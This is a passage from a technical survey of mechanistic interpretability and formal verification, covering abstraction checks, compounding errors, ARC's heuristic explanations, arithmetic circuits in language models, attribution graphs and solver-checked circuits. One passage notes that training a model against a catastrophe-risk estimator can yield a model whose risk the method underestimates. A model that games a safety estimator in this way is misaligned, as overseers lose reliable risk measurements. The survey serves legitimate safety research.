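No such limit holds for replaceability. Suppose a network takes a digit from 0 to 9 and outputs whether it is even. Its first layer passes the digit on, and its second layer works out the answer. A researcher wrongly describes the first layer as "add 2". This description passes its component check, in which the researcher inserts the digit plus 2 after the first layer. The second layer still gives the right answer because adding 2 doesn't change whether a number is even. The researcher describes the second layer with a table for the digits 0 to 9, which also passes its component check on every input.

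When the two descriptions run together, however, an input of 8 or 9 sends 10 or 11 to the table, which has no entry for either. Both steps had a component error of zero, yet the combination fails on 20% of inputs. (A component equivalence check would have caught the mistake in the first step.)

The inserted activity can differ from the activity it replaced even when the answer stays the same, and the next step of the description may depend on that difference. Palumbo and colleagues recover the k × e limit only by assuming that γ exactly undoes α and that every step of the network is reversible. The second assumption fails for a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero.

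Even a replacement that carries the right symbol can disturb the network, because γ supplies only one pattern of activity for each symbol, often an average. That pattern may lack details that later layers use, or be unlike anything those layers normally receive.

### A network that tries every assignment

Palumbo and colleagues tested their axioms on a transformer with two blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP. They trained it on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause requires at least one of two conditions. For example, "A or B" and "B or not C" both hold if A is true and B and C are false. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network answered 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

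They describe the network in three steps:

1. Parse: the first block gathers the two conditions of each clause into one position.
2. Evaluate: 34 of the 512 hidden neurons in the second block's MLP test the formula under particular assignments of true and false.
3. Combine: the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so a small network can try them all. Each extra variable would double the number.

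Palumbo and colleagues wrote two descriptions of the neurons. The simple one lists the assignments that activate each neuron. For example, neuron 36 activates if the formula is true when the first two variables are true and the other three are false. The detailed one uses small decision trees, which can include exceptions. In it, neuron 36 stays inactive if the formula is also true when only the second and fourth variables are true.

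The table gives the error for each check with the detailed description. The figures are upper limits at 95% confidence.

| Check | Parse | Evaluate | Combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.43% |
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Component replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 1.28% |

The parsing step matched the network on every test formula if "A or B" and "B or A" count as the same clause. Counting them as different raises the error to 85%. Ignoring the order is reasonable because the order makes no logical difference and hardly affects the second block.

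Even with a perfect match, replacing the first block's activity changed the final answer on about 4% of formulas. The replacement had the right clauses, so the changes must come from what it left out. It used one typical pattern for each clause, without any influence from earlier clauses, and average activity everywhere else.

At the evaluation step, the description makes an error on a formula if it is wrong about any of the 34 neurons. Most of these errors don't affect the answer, because several neurons often respond to the same formula. The simple description made more of these errors than the detailed one, on 30.9% of formulas, but it changed fewer answers (0.29% compared with 1.28%). A description that predicts a network's internal states better can therefore reproduce its answers less well.

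The low replaceability errors also depend on the value γ assigns to active neurons. The abstraction map counts a neuron as active if its value is above 0.5, but Palumbo and colleagues inserted a value of 2 for each active neuron. Without this amplification, the detailed description changed 24.9% of the answers instead of 1.28%. In the real network, several moderately active neurons may have to add up before the answer becomes "satisfiable", and a description that only labels neurons "active" or "inactive" doesn't record how active they are.

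### What the component checks missed

To find out what researchers lose by skipping the prefix checks, Palumbo and colleagues damaged their description of the parsing step. They replaced each clause in its output with a random clause 1% of the time. With ten clauses per formula, this affects about 9.6% of formulas.

| Equivalence check | Parse | Evaluate | Combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component, original | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.43% |
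| Component, damaged | 9.42% | 18.2% | 0.43% |
| Prefix, original | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Prefix, damaged | 9.55% | 21.2% | 3.15% |

The component check detected the damage in the parsing step, but the component errors of the later steps stayed the same. Only the prefix checks showed how far the damage spread, including the rise in the final answer's error from 1.28% to 3.15%.

The component errors alone would have made the description look less accurate than it was. For the damaged version, they add up to 28%, about nine times the measured error in the final answer. Most mistakes don't affect the final answer because the last step depends only on whether any neuron is active, and a mistake about one neuron seldom changes that. In this study, the prefix checks mainly helped by showing that the description was far more accurate than the union bound could guarantee. A three-step network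 is weak evidence about deep networks, where errors have more chances both to spread and to be masked by later steps.

Palumbo and colleagues also returned to the network that adds modulo 113. They point out that Nanda and colleagues' original evidence resembled the component checks but included nothing like the prefix checks. They ran all four checks and found no disagreements. But the network's internal values are continuous, so they had to decide which values count as equal. After the second of three steps, they treated two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the equivalence error at that step was 100%.

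### Errors that grow from layer to layer

With continuous values, every description is slightly off at every layer, and it's more useful to ask how large the error is than how often it occurs. Suppose the description of each layer adds an error of at most 0.01, and each layer at most doubles any error it receives. The largest possible error after k layers is then

Eₖ = 2Eₖ₋₁ + 0.01 = 0.01 × (2ᵏ − 1).

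This gives a limit of 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two, 0.07 after three, 10.23 after ten and more than 10,000 after twenty. If the layers passed errors on without enlarging them, the limit after ten layers would be only 0.1. Halving the error in each layer's description halves the limit, which is about the same reduction as removing one layer.

The actual error can be far smaller, because a layer that doubles some errors doesn't double all of them. Suppose the activity has 100 dimensions, and each layer doubles errors along one direction and halves them along the other 99. An error in a random direction then typically shrinks to about 54% of its size. Suppose also that the doubled direction is unrelated to the incoming error at every layer, and that the errors that different layers add are unrelated to each other. The typical error after ten layers is then about 0.012, compared with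 a worst-case limit of 10.23.

To use the smaller figure in a proof, researchers would have to show that errors from earlier layers don't line up with the directions that later layers enlarge.

### Noise in the maximum-finding transformers

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem within a single layer. The attention table in their maximum-finding transformers is the product of four matrices. After they removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainder looked like random noise.

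Multiplied together, these leftovers hardly matter. In the main network they studied, the leftovers change the difference between two attention scores in the same row by less than 1.85. On the same scale, the score rises by about 7 from one number to the next, so the noise is worth about a quarter of a step. (The figure of 1.24 in the previous section is this rise after the network has divided the scores by about 5.7.)

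A shorter proof is supposed to avoid multiplying out the whole table, so it has to bound the product with less computation. The results vary greatly depending on the method.

| Method | Limit on the change |
|---|---|
| Compute the leftover table exactly | 1.85 |
| Multiply the matrices, then use the most that the product can stretch any vector | 10.7 |
| Find the most that each matrix can stretch any vector, then multiply these factors | 43 |
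| Combine the sizes of entries and row differences without multiplying the matrices | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices (their Frobenius norms) | 2,732 |

In the third row, the four matrices can stretch a vector by factors of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. Comparing two entries adds a factor of √2, which gives 43. An error could grow this much only if each matrix turned it towards the direction the next one stretches most.

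A limit of 97 equals the rise in attention over about 14 steps between neighboring numbers. The limit of 2,732 is about six times the rise over the full range from 0 to 63, so a proof that used it could not show that the network attends more to larger numbers at all. When Gross and colleagues used the method that gives 97, the average certified accuracy was 31.6%, compared with 67.5% for a proof that multiplied some of the matrices together.

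They call this problem compounding structureless noise. They speculate that many networks have no short, readable explanation for why small errors don't build up, and they cite work on error correction in networks with random weights. If that is right, researchers could understand a network's algorithm completely and still be unable to prove a useful bound.

### Reusing checked parts

Researchers can limit the work by building new networks from parts they have already checked. For example, Quirke and colleagues put a network trained to add inside a larger one, then trained the combination to add and subtract.

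Subtraction can reuse much of the circuit for addition. To compute 52 − 38, for example, the circuit can replace each digit of 38 with its difference from 9, which gives 61, then compute 52 + 61 + 1 = 114 and drop the leading 1 to get 14. The extra 1 enters the last column as a carry, so checking the adder only on sums with no carry into that column would not cover its use in subtraction.

The old check also applies only if the part stays the same. If training continues after the part is added, its weights may change, and researchers have to check it again. They also have to confirm that the larger network uses the part, since retraining can cause a model to bypass it, as happened with an installed program in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*. Reuse can therefore save the work of checking a part's internals, but researchers still need to run prefix checks on the connections between parts.

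### Assuming that there is no pattern

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, would give up on worst-case proofs for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways that have nothing to do with how it works. Ruling these out requires proving that a pattern is absent, which is often extremely hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although the digits look random and everyone expects this to be true.

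ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which gives the best estimate on the assumption that there is no pattern unless someone has pointed one out. For π, the estimate is one tenth. The figure of 0.012 for the ten layers above comes from the same kind of reasoning, because it depends on the unproven assumption that the errors are unrelated to the directions that the layers enlarge.

Researchers already reason this way about circuits. When one curve-detecting neuron feeds another, they usually assume that no other neuron cancels the signal unless they find one that does. A heuristic explanation is therefore open to revision, unlike a proof.

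ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of a maximum-finding transformer. It roughly follows Gross and colleagues' cubic proof, but estimates the error terms instead of assuming their worst-case values. According to ARC, its estimates of the network's accuracy are much closer to the true value than the proven bounds are.

### Surprise accounting

An estimate needs some other standard of quality, since nobody can judge it by the length of its proof and the tightness of its bound. ARC proposes to count how surprising a behavior remains once the explanation is known:

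total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Both terms are measured in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. Each feature of the network that could have been otherwise adds bits to an explanation, so a long list of special cases adds many bits.

ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs, made of AND, OR and NOT gates. It outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

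The final gate is an OR gate. Specifying this takes one bit, because it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise. Further explanations can also use the related patterns of gates in the circuit's two halves.

| Explanation | Cost of explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
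| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other. One half must output TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. Here the best explanation is also a proof, but this need not be true in general.

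The third row barely improves on the second, even though it's an essential step towards the fourth. Someone who searched for explanations by adding one pattern at a time might have stopped there.

ARC counts a behavior as fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization that produced the network. ARC knew that number for the logic circuit because it had designed the circuit, but the number is much harder to determine for a trained network.

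### Very small networks that remain unexplained

For practical work, ARC uses a simpler test. An estimate worked out from a network's structure should be at least as accurate, on average, as one obtained by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The failure rate is 10⁻¹⁸, so measuring it directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. Researchers could instead use about three million inputs to estimate the three chances separately, then multiply them.

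The results ARC reported in 2025 were mostly about random objects rather than trained networks, and ARC had not yet published the details. It had a method that matched sampling at estimating how often a random direction falls on the positive side of several random planes at once. For MLPs with random weights, it had a method that estimates averages, correlations and similar statistics at one layer from those at the layer before, supported by successful experiments and a sketch of a proof. It also had a partial solution for two-layer MLPs in which only the second layer is trained. ARC has since described more general methods for a family of related problems.

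In 2026, ARC turned to small trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* collection contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks apply the same operation once for each number, so a longer list has much the same effect as more layers.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
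|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

The smallest network divides its possible inputs into a few regions and applies a linear formula in each. ARC checked the regions one by one and estimated an error rate of 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs for similar precision. The explanation had a total surprise of about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible match for the amount of optimization in training. But the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this approach soon becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter network, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and the result only roughly matched sampling.

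For the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out what several of the 16 neurons do. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. In the list 3, 9, 7, for example, the largest number with the 9 left out is 7, which is the second-largest in the full list. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that was right 99% of the time, more often than the trained one. The handmade network needed 22 neurons, though, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in it.

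ARC's account of the trained neurons also relied on approximations. The approximation errors, which ARC had not dealt with, became more significant as it analyzed more complex neurons. ARC could not turn its partial understanding into an estimate that matched random sampling, and said that doing so would be a major breakthrough. Giving up worst-case bounds makes compounding errors less damaging, but researchers still have to work out how the errors combine.

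### What an estimate gives up

A certified bound holds even if the researchers have misunderstood the mechanism. A heuristic estimate can be too high or too low, and it is most likely to be wrong when there is a pattern nobody has noticed. In ARC's example, the estimated failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸ assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the failure rate would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

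Random sampling also gives only an estimate, but that estimate has a margin of error for the particular network being tested, such as the 1.2% limit after 256 clean passes. ARC's standard requires accuracy only on average, over random contexts or random training runs, so an estimate can meet the standard and still be far off for one network.

ARC also doesn't require explanations to be verifiable. In the version of its proposal that covers finding explanations, a second algorithm would build the explanation while the network trains, and the estimator would use the result without checking it. ARC notes that checking explanations would require much more computation. The explanations could also be as large as the network and just as hard for people to read, so this approach may give up the readable algorithm as well as the guarantee.

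These losses matter most if developers train a network against the estimate. ARC plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Such training can lower the estimate by making the model safer or by finding a model whose risk the method underestimates. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate during such training. A valid proof has that property, because it holds for the final weights no matter how training found them.

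## What limits abstraction and verification in larger models

ARC could only partly explain a network with 432 parameters, and language models have billions. A model that large may do a task without using any short algorithm, so no short description of it would be accurate. Or it may use a short algorithm that takes too much computation to find and check. More computing power helps only with the second problem.

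### Thousands of rules for arithmetic

Arithmetic is a natural place to look for a short algorithm because schoolchildren learn one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism behind arithmetic in four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token.

A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLPs do most of the remaining computation. In the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers are enough for each operation. That is 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, or 3,200 in total.

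Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to different properties, such as an even first number. Each rule adds a little to the right answer's score, and together they can single it out. For example, only three of the 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180 end in 8, and only one of those, 158, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

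Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. When they disabled all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule dropped by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it dropped less on other prompts. The model still got most of these sums right because other rules supported the same answers.

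The list of rules isn't enough to predict which sums the model gets wrong. Across 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. This is partly because a neuron can fail to respond to a number that fits its rule. To predict the mistakes, a description would therefore have to include the strengths and exceptions of thousands of rules.

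Researchers have enough computing power to test a larger model on every input in a small domain. For example, only about 500,000 additions of two whole numbers have a total of at most 1,000, so researchers could run them all and list every mistake. They would then know exactly how accurate the model is on that domain, but they would still have no short account of how it adds.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the types of rule by looking for patterns people can recognize. A different set of patterns might give a shorter description.

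### The clock algorithm in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed such a description for three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. The task was to add two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the activity for a number a as a mixture of nine quantities, which are a itself and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

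Each value of T gives a circle. On the circle for T = 10, the number 27 is seven tenths of the way around, in the same place as 7 and 17. The circles share one straight direction, along which the numbers increase, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a generalized helix.

They argue that the models add by a form of the clock algorithm, which small networks use for modular addition. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers (numbered from 0), it has four steps:

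1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own position.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the final position.
3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into a score for the answer.

To test the first step, researchers gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's activity for that number. Inserting the model's real activity for the right number raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34. Inserting the helix's approximation of that activity raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, which suggests that the fit reflects structure in the model and not just the flexibility of the fitting method.

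The evidence is weakest for the third step, the addition itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this calculation in the model. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition had the same gap.

The account also may not extend to larger numbers. GPT-J's activity changes abruptly at 100, so the model seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. All four periods divide evenly into 100, so 95 and 195 fall at the same point on every circle, and the model needs other information to tell them apart. Even on two-digit numbers, GPT-J gets only 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right. The replacement experiments used sums that the model answers correctly, so they mainly show how it gets sums right.

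The two accounts may describe many of the same neurons. A neuron that reads the circle for 10 responds to sums with certain last digits, so Nikankin and colleagues could classify it as following a last-digit rule. A neuron that reads the circle for 100 responds to a range of sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled the 4,587 most important neurons in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, as mixtures of such waves. The modeled neurons did about 75% as well as the real ones.

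The helix is therefore a much shorter description than a list of rules, but it leaves out about a quarter of those neurons' performance. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such features and consider them only part of the mechanism. The helix is a reasonable description of how GPT-J represents numbers, but it isn't enough to prove which sums GPT-J gets right, because the missing quarter could change any of the answers.

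### Attribution graphs and their error terms

The AI company Anthropic has a method that doesn't require researchers to guess an algorithm in advance. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how it works:

1. Train a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many have a recognizable meaning, such as "Texas". Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
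2. Run the model on a prompt, and keep its attention patterns and normalization fixed at the values they take there.
3. Add an error node wherever the substitute's output differs from the real MLP's, to make up the difference.
4. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draw the contributions as a graph.
5. Remove the less important parts, then test the rest by changing the features' activity in the original model.

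After the third step, the substitute matches the model exactly on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes would produce it even if the features were useless.

Without error nodes or fixed attention patterns, the best substitute for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, and the original model got them right with less than 80% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues note that errors can compound across layers, as they do in other layer-by-layer descriptions.

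The technical blog post *cross layer transcoders attribution graphs circuit tracing* reports that the features failed to reproduce 21.7% of the MLP activity in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, by a normalized measure. It also reports a replacement score of 0.61, which means researchers can trace 61% of the paths leading to the answer, weighted by strength, back to the input through features alone. The other 39% start at error nodes, which the features do not explain.

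In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activates features for Texas and then for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step, although the model also has a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

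Arithmetic in the same model also looks like a collection of rules. A blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes "lookup table" features. One responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Such a feature determines only the last digit, so the model must work out the size of the sum another way.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Each graph describes a single prompt, so researchers need further evidence before they can claim that the same mechanism operates on others. The graphs also don't explain why attention heads read from one token and not another, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

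*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) questions whether the graphs show the right steps, using a toy network whose mechanism is known. The transcoder sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step paths that gave the same outputs. Suppose the network detects A, uses A to compute B, and uses B to compute the answer. A transcoder feature that detects A can write directly to every later layer, so it can supply both B and the answer. The graph then has no arrow from B to the answer, even though changing B in the network would change the answer.

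The usual training penalty, which favors transcoders that use few features, can encourage this. The paper found preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in language models. The blog post reports that paths in cross-layer graphs average 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer has its own transcoder. The shorter paths are easier to read, but some may leave out steps that the model takes.

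### One algorithm in models of different sizes

Arithmetic may be an unfavorable case. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found a more stable mechanism for the Mary-and-John task. They analyzed the algorithm in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each Pythia model has copies saved at 154 points in training.

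The smallest of these models follows much the same three steps as the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small. For each step, Tigges and colleagues compared the effect of disabling the heads responsible with the effect of disabling every head that could feed into the next step. The first effect was generally more than 50% as large as the second, and more than 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. These percentages stayed fairly steady through the rest of training and were also high in the larger models.

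Individual heads changed roles during training. One head in the 160-million-parameter model copied names early in training and then stopped, and other heads took over. The smallest model lacked one type of head that the larger ones used to detect repeated names. Larger models tended to have circuits with more components, and the correlation between model size and number of components was between 0.6 and 0.9 across four tasks.

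These results are encouraging for abstraction, because a description worked out on a small model can be a good first hypothesis about a large one. They help less with verification, because a proof about one set of heads doesn't cover a different set that has taken over the same function. Researchers would have to check each model again. With a score of 50%, other mechanisms may also contribute to a step.

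Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can learn and that larger models do little better on. They warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms, and that all their models came from one family with the same architecture and training data.

### Why attention is hard for exact solvers

Even when a model uses a short algorithm, checking it can take too much computation. Solvers treat the model's activations as unknowns and search for values that violate a claim. They work best when every operation is a weighted sum of the unknowns, with fixed weights.

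A neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero fits this approach fairly well. The solver splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether the neuron's input is negative, and each case involves only weighted sums. There can be very many combinations of cases, but the solver can often rule out large groups at once.

Attention doesn't break down in this way. Before any scaling, the score that a head at position i gives to position j is

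xᵢᵀ M xⱼ,

where M is a fixed matrix and both xᵢ and xⱼ depend on the input. The score is therefore a sum of products of unknowns. The head then multiplies its attention weights, which are also unknown, by the values that it copies. A product of two unknowns is a curved function, and no finite number of weighted-sum cases reproduces it exactly.

A solver can replace each product with a range of possible values, but the ranges are often too wide. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, then x times x is between 0 and 1, but a method that treats the two factors as independent will allow anything from −1 to 1. It may then report a possible failure that no input can cause. Exact methods for such products exist, but their running time can grow extremely fast with the number of unknowns.

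Layer normalization adds division and square roots to the computation. Neel Somani reports in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* that direct encodings of circuits from a GPT-2-scale model, which uses vectors of 768 numbers, remained intractable for these solvers.

### Finding the circuit in the first place

Researchers have to find a circuit before they can check it. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible sets of heads, even without counting the MLPs.

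In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the circuit discovery problem can't be solved efficiently in general, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. Their results concern MLPs, which are simpler than transformers. Many of the problems stay hard even when certain features of the network or circuit, such as its depth, are small. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general either.

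Some more modest problems are tractable, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which may still contain many useless components.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier than the hardest cases. Tigges and colleagues found circuits at many points in training. They used a fast method to estimate each connection's importance, then kept the smallest set of connections they found that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. Nobody knows how close such circuits are to the smallest possible ones. The team also says that researchers have no definitive way to check that a circuit includes everything relevant.

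### Certifying a finding near one input

One way to work within these limits is to prove a narrower claim. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* takes an observation about one input, such as "this head attends most to the repeated name", and tries to prove that it stays true however the numbers in the token vectors change, as long as none changes by more than a small, set amount.

The method describes all the allowed changes with polynomials, so it can keep the products in attention scores exact where many other verifiers approximate them. It also uses the fact that attention weights add up to one. Suppose that, after the allowed changes, a head's weights on three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. The ranges alone would allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5, but the third weight is at least 0.2, so the total would be at least 1.2. The first token therefore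 keeps the most attention.

The table shows how often the method certified that a head's main target stays the same. A separate search looked for changes that would move the target, and its results put an upper limit on what any valid method could certify.

| Model and layer | Largest change | Certified | Upper limit | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 0.7 s |
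| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 s |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 45 min |

The results are close to the limit in the first layer and get worse with depth and model size. The table goes no further than the second of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers, and that model has only 355 million parameters.

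The guarantee is also weaker after the first layer, where the method relies on an estimate of the approximation error. The researchers got this estimate by sampling and multiplied it by a safety factor of up to 2. They looked for counterexamples on 150 inputs, with three sizes of change for each, and found none. This search tests the estimate but doesn't prove it, so the results for later layers aren't strictly certified bounds. A fully proved alternative exists, but it gives much looser bounds.

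These neighborhoods contain only the original sentence, since changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The researchers partly addressed this by certifying regions that were each spanned by five paraphrases of the same length and so contained a handful of real sentences. In BERT-tiny, one head kept its main target in 43% to 57% of cases across three such regions, and the other did so in 0% to 57%.

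The certificates can still change how researchers interpret an earlier result. One of Wang and colleagues' two heads for repeated names almost always failed this test, even under the smallest change, while both heads in another pair passed it on all 60 sentences. The original finding may be correct for ordinary inputs, but it doesn't show that the two heads for repeated names are equally reliable.

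### Training models with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers, which are easier to understand because each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed everything that a particular task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar language-modeling performance.

A person can follow every connection in one of these circuits, which determines whether a piece of Python text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP turns the opening mark into two signals, one indicating that it is a quotation mark and one indicating its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

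Sparse weights make a circuit easier to find and read, but they don't remove the products in attention, so the circuit may still be hard for a solver to check. A readable circuit can also be incorrect, like the bracket circuit that fails on long lists.

The larger problem is that making the weights sparser made the models worse at predicting text. Sparse models also take far more computation to train than ordinary models of the same ability. Larger models had a better trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also have preliminary results on using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one, which would matter more for models already in use.

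### Building a circuit that a solver can check

Somani changed an existing model until a solver could handle part of it. The starting point was a model of GPT-2's size with attention and MLP functions that are easier to verify. The task was again to choose the closing quotation mark. After searches for an exact, sparse circuit had failed on fresh prompts, the project took these steps:

1. Remove all 25 layer normalizations by gradually replacing them with fixed scaling during further training. This barely affected the model's predictions of ordinary text.
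2. Replace the attention patterns of two heads with short programs that decide where to read from the tokens and their positions.
3. Freeze every other part of the model, and adjust only what the two program heads copy and write.
4. Extract a circuit again, which left one of the two heads.

The final circuit has three connections, from the token vectors to the first MLP, from the first MLP to the program head, and from the program head to the output. For a given prompt, the program fixes where the head attends, so the problem given to the solver no longer contains products of unknowns.

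The proof covers 1,280 prompts, half for each type of mark, and took 67 seconds. On all of them, the circuit chooses the right mark and isn't affected by irrelevant content. Each connection is necessary for 640 prompts. The choice also stays the same if every number in the final vector changes by up to 0.01.

Normalization removal makes the last property simple to check. If the right mark leads the wrong one by m, and u and v are their output weights, the choice is safe from any change smaller than

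m / Σ|uₖ − vₖ|.

For example, with a lead of 3 and weight differences that add up to 200, the limit would be 0.015. The smallest limit on any of the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515.

Running the circuit on 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check its answers. The solver adds a guarantee about small changes to the vector just before the output, which cover infinitely many cases, but the proof doesn't cover changes to the text.

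### What the proof leaves out

The full model rarely needs the circuit. When Somani disabled both original heads before installing any program, the model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. It has a backup route, so the heads are necessary for only 24 prompts. The backup still worked in the final model, where disabling both program heads again left 1,256 correct answers.

Only the program heads could change during the last round of training, so the rest of the model could not learn a new way to bypass them in that round. The proof therefore shows that the three-connection circuit can do the task by itself, but the full model may usually reach its answer in another way.

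The proof also has a narrow domain. The project used all 1,280 prompts to build the circuit, so none were left to test whether it generalizes, and the solver had already found that the circuit fails on an input outside the domain. The proof compares only the scores of the two quotation marks, so it would still hold if the model scored a third token above both. It does not cover bracket matching, for which the project did not build a circuit, or how the original model's attention heads worked.

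Somani acknowledges these limits and describes the result as a way to build something verifiable. The result can't show whether an unmodified model has a short algorithm, because the researcher supplied the program. For a task with a known correct procedure, though, supplying one may be better than extracting whatever the model learned. Quirke and colleagues followed similar reasoning when they reused their adder in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024). Most tasks people want a language model to do, though, have no known correct procedure.

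### Complete explanations or useful ones

Researchers disagree about what to aim for, given these limits. Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, defends pursuing complete circuit explanations, in which the circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behavior. Gao sees this as a long-term bet that deep understanding will carry over to new models, while shallower findings may not.

The bracket circuit supports Gao's case because knowing its full mechanism exposed a failure that tests on short lists would have missed. The group-operation networks also support it, since interventions on them seemed to confirm a wrong explanation until researchers attempted a proof.

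Neel Nanda, who led the work on the network that adds modulo 113, argues for a more pragmatic approach in which researchers work on real models and judge progress by measured results, even if they understand a model only in part. For example, the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku leave much of its computation unexplained, but they were good enough for researchers to predict the effect of replacing Texas with California. Nobody has a complete explanation of a model as capable as Claude 3.5 Haiku, and current models are far more capable.

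Under Nanda's standard, a measured result covers only the cases someone measured, so a partial explanation can pass every practical test and still miss the mechanism that takes over on an unusual input. This weakness matters little if researchers want to find a problem or steer a model's behavior, since they can see whether they succeeded. It is serious if they want to claim that a model never does something, and Gao has the better argument there.

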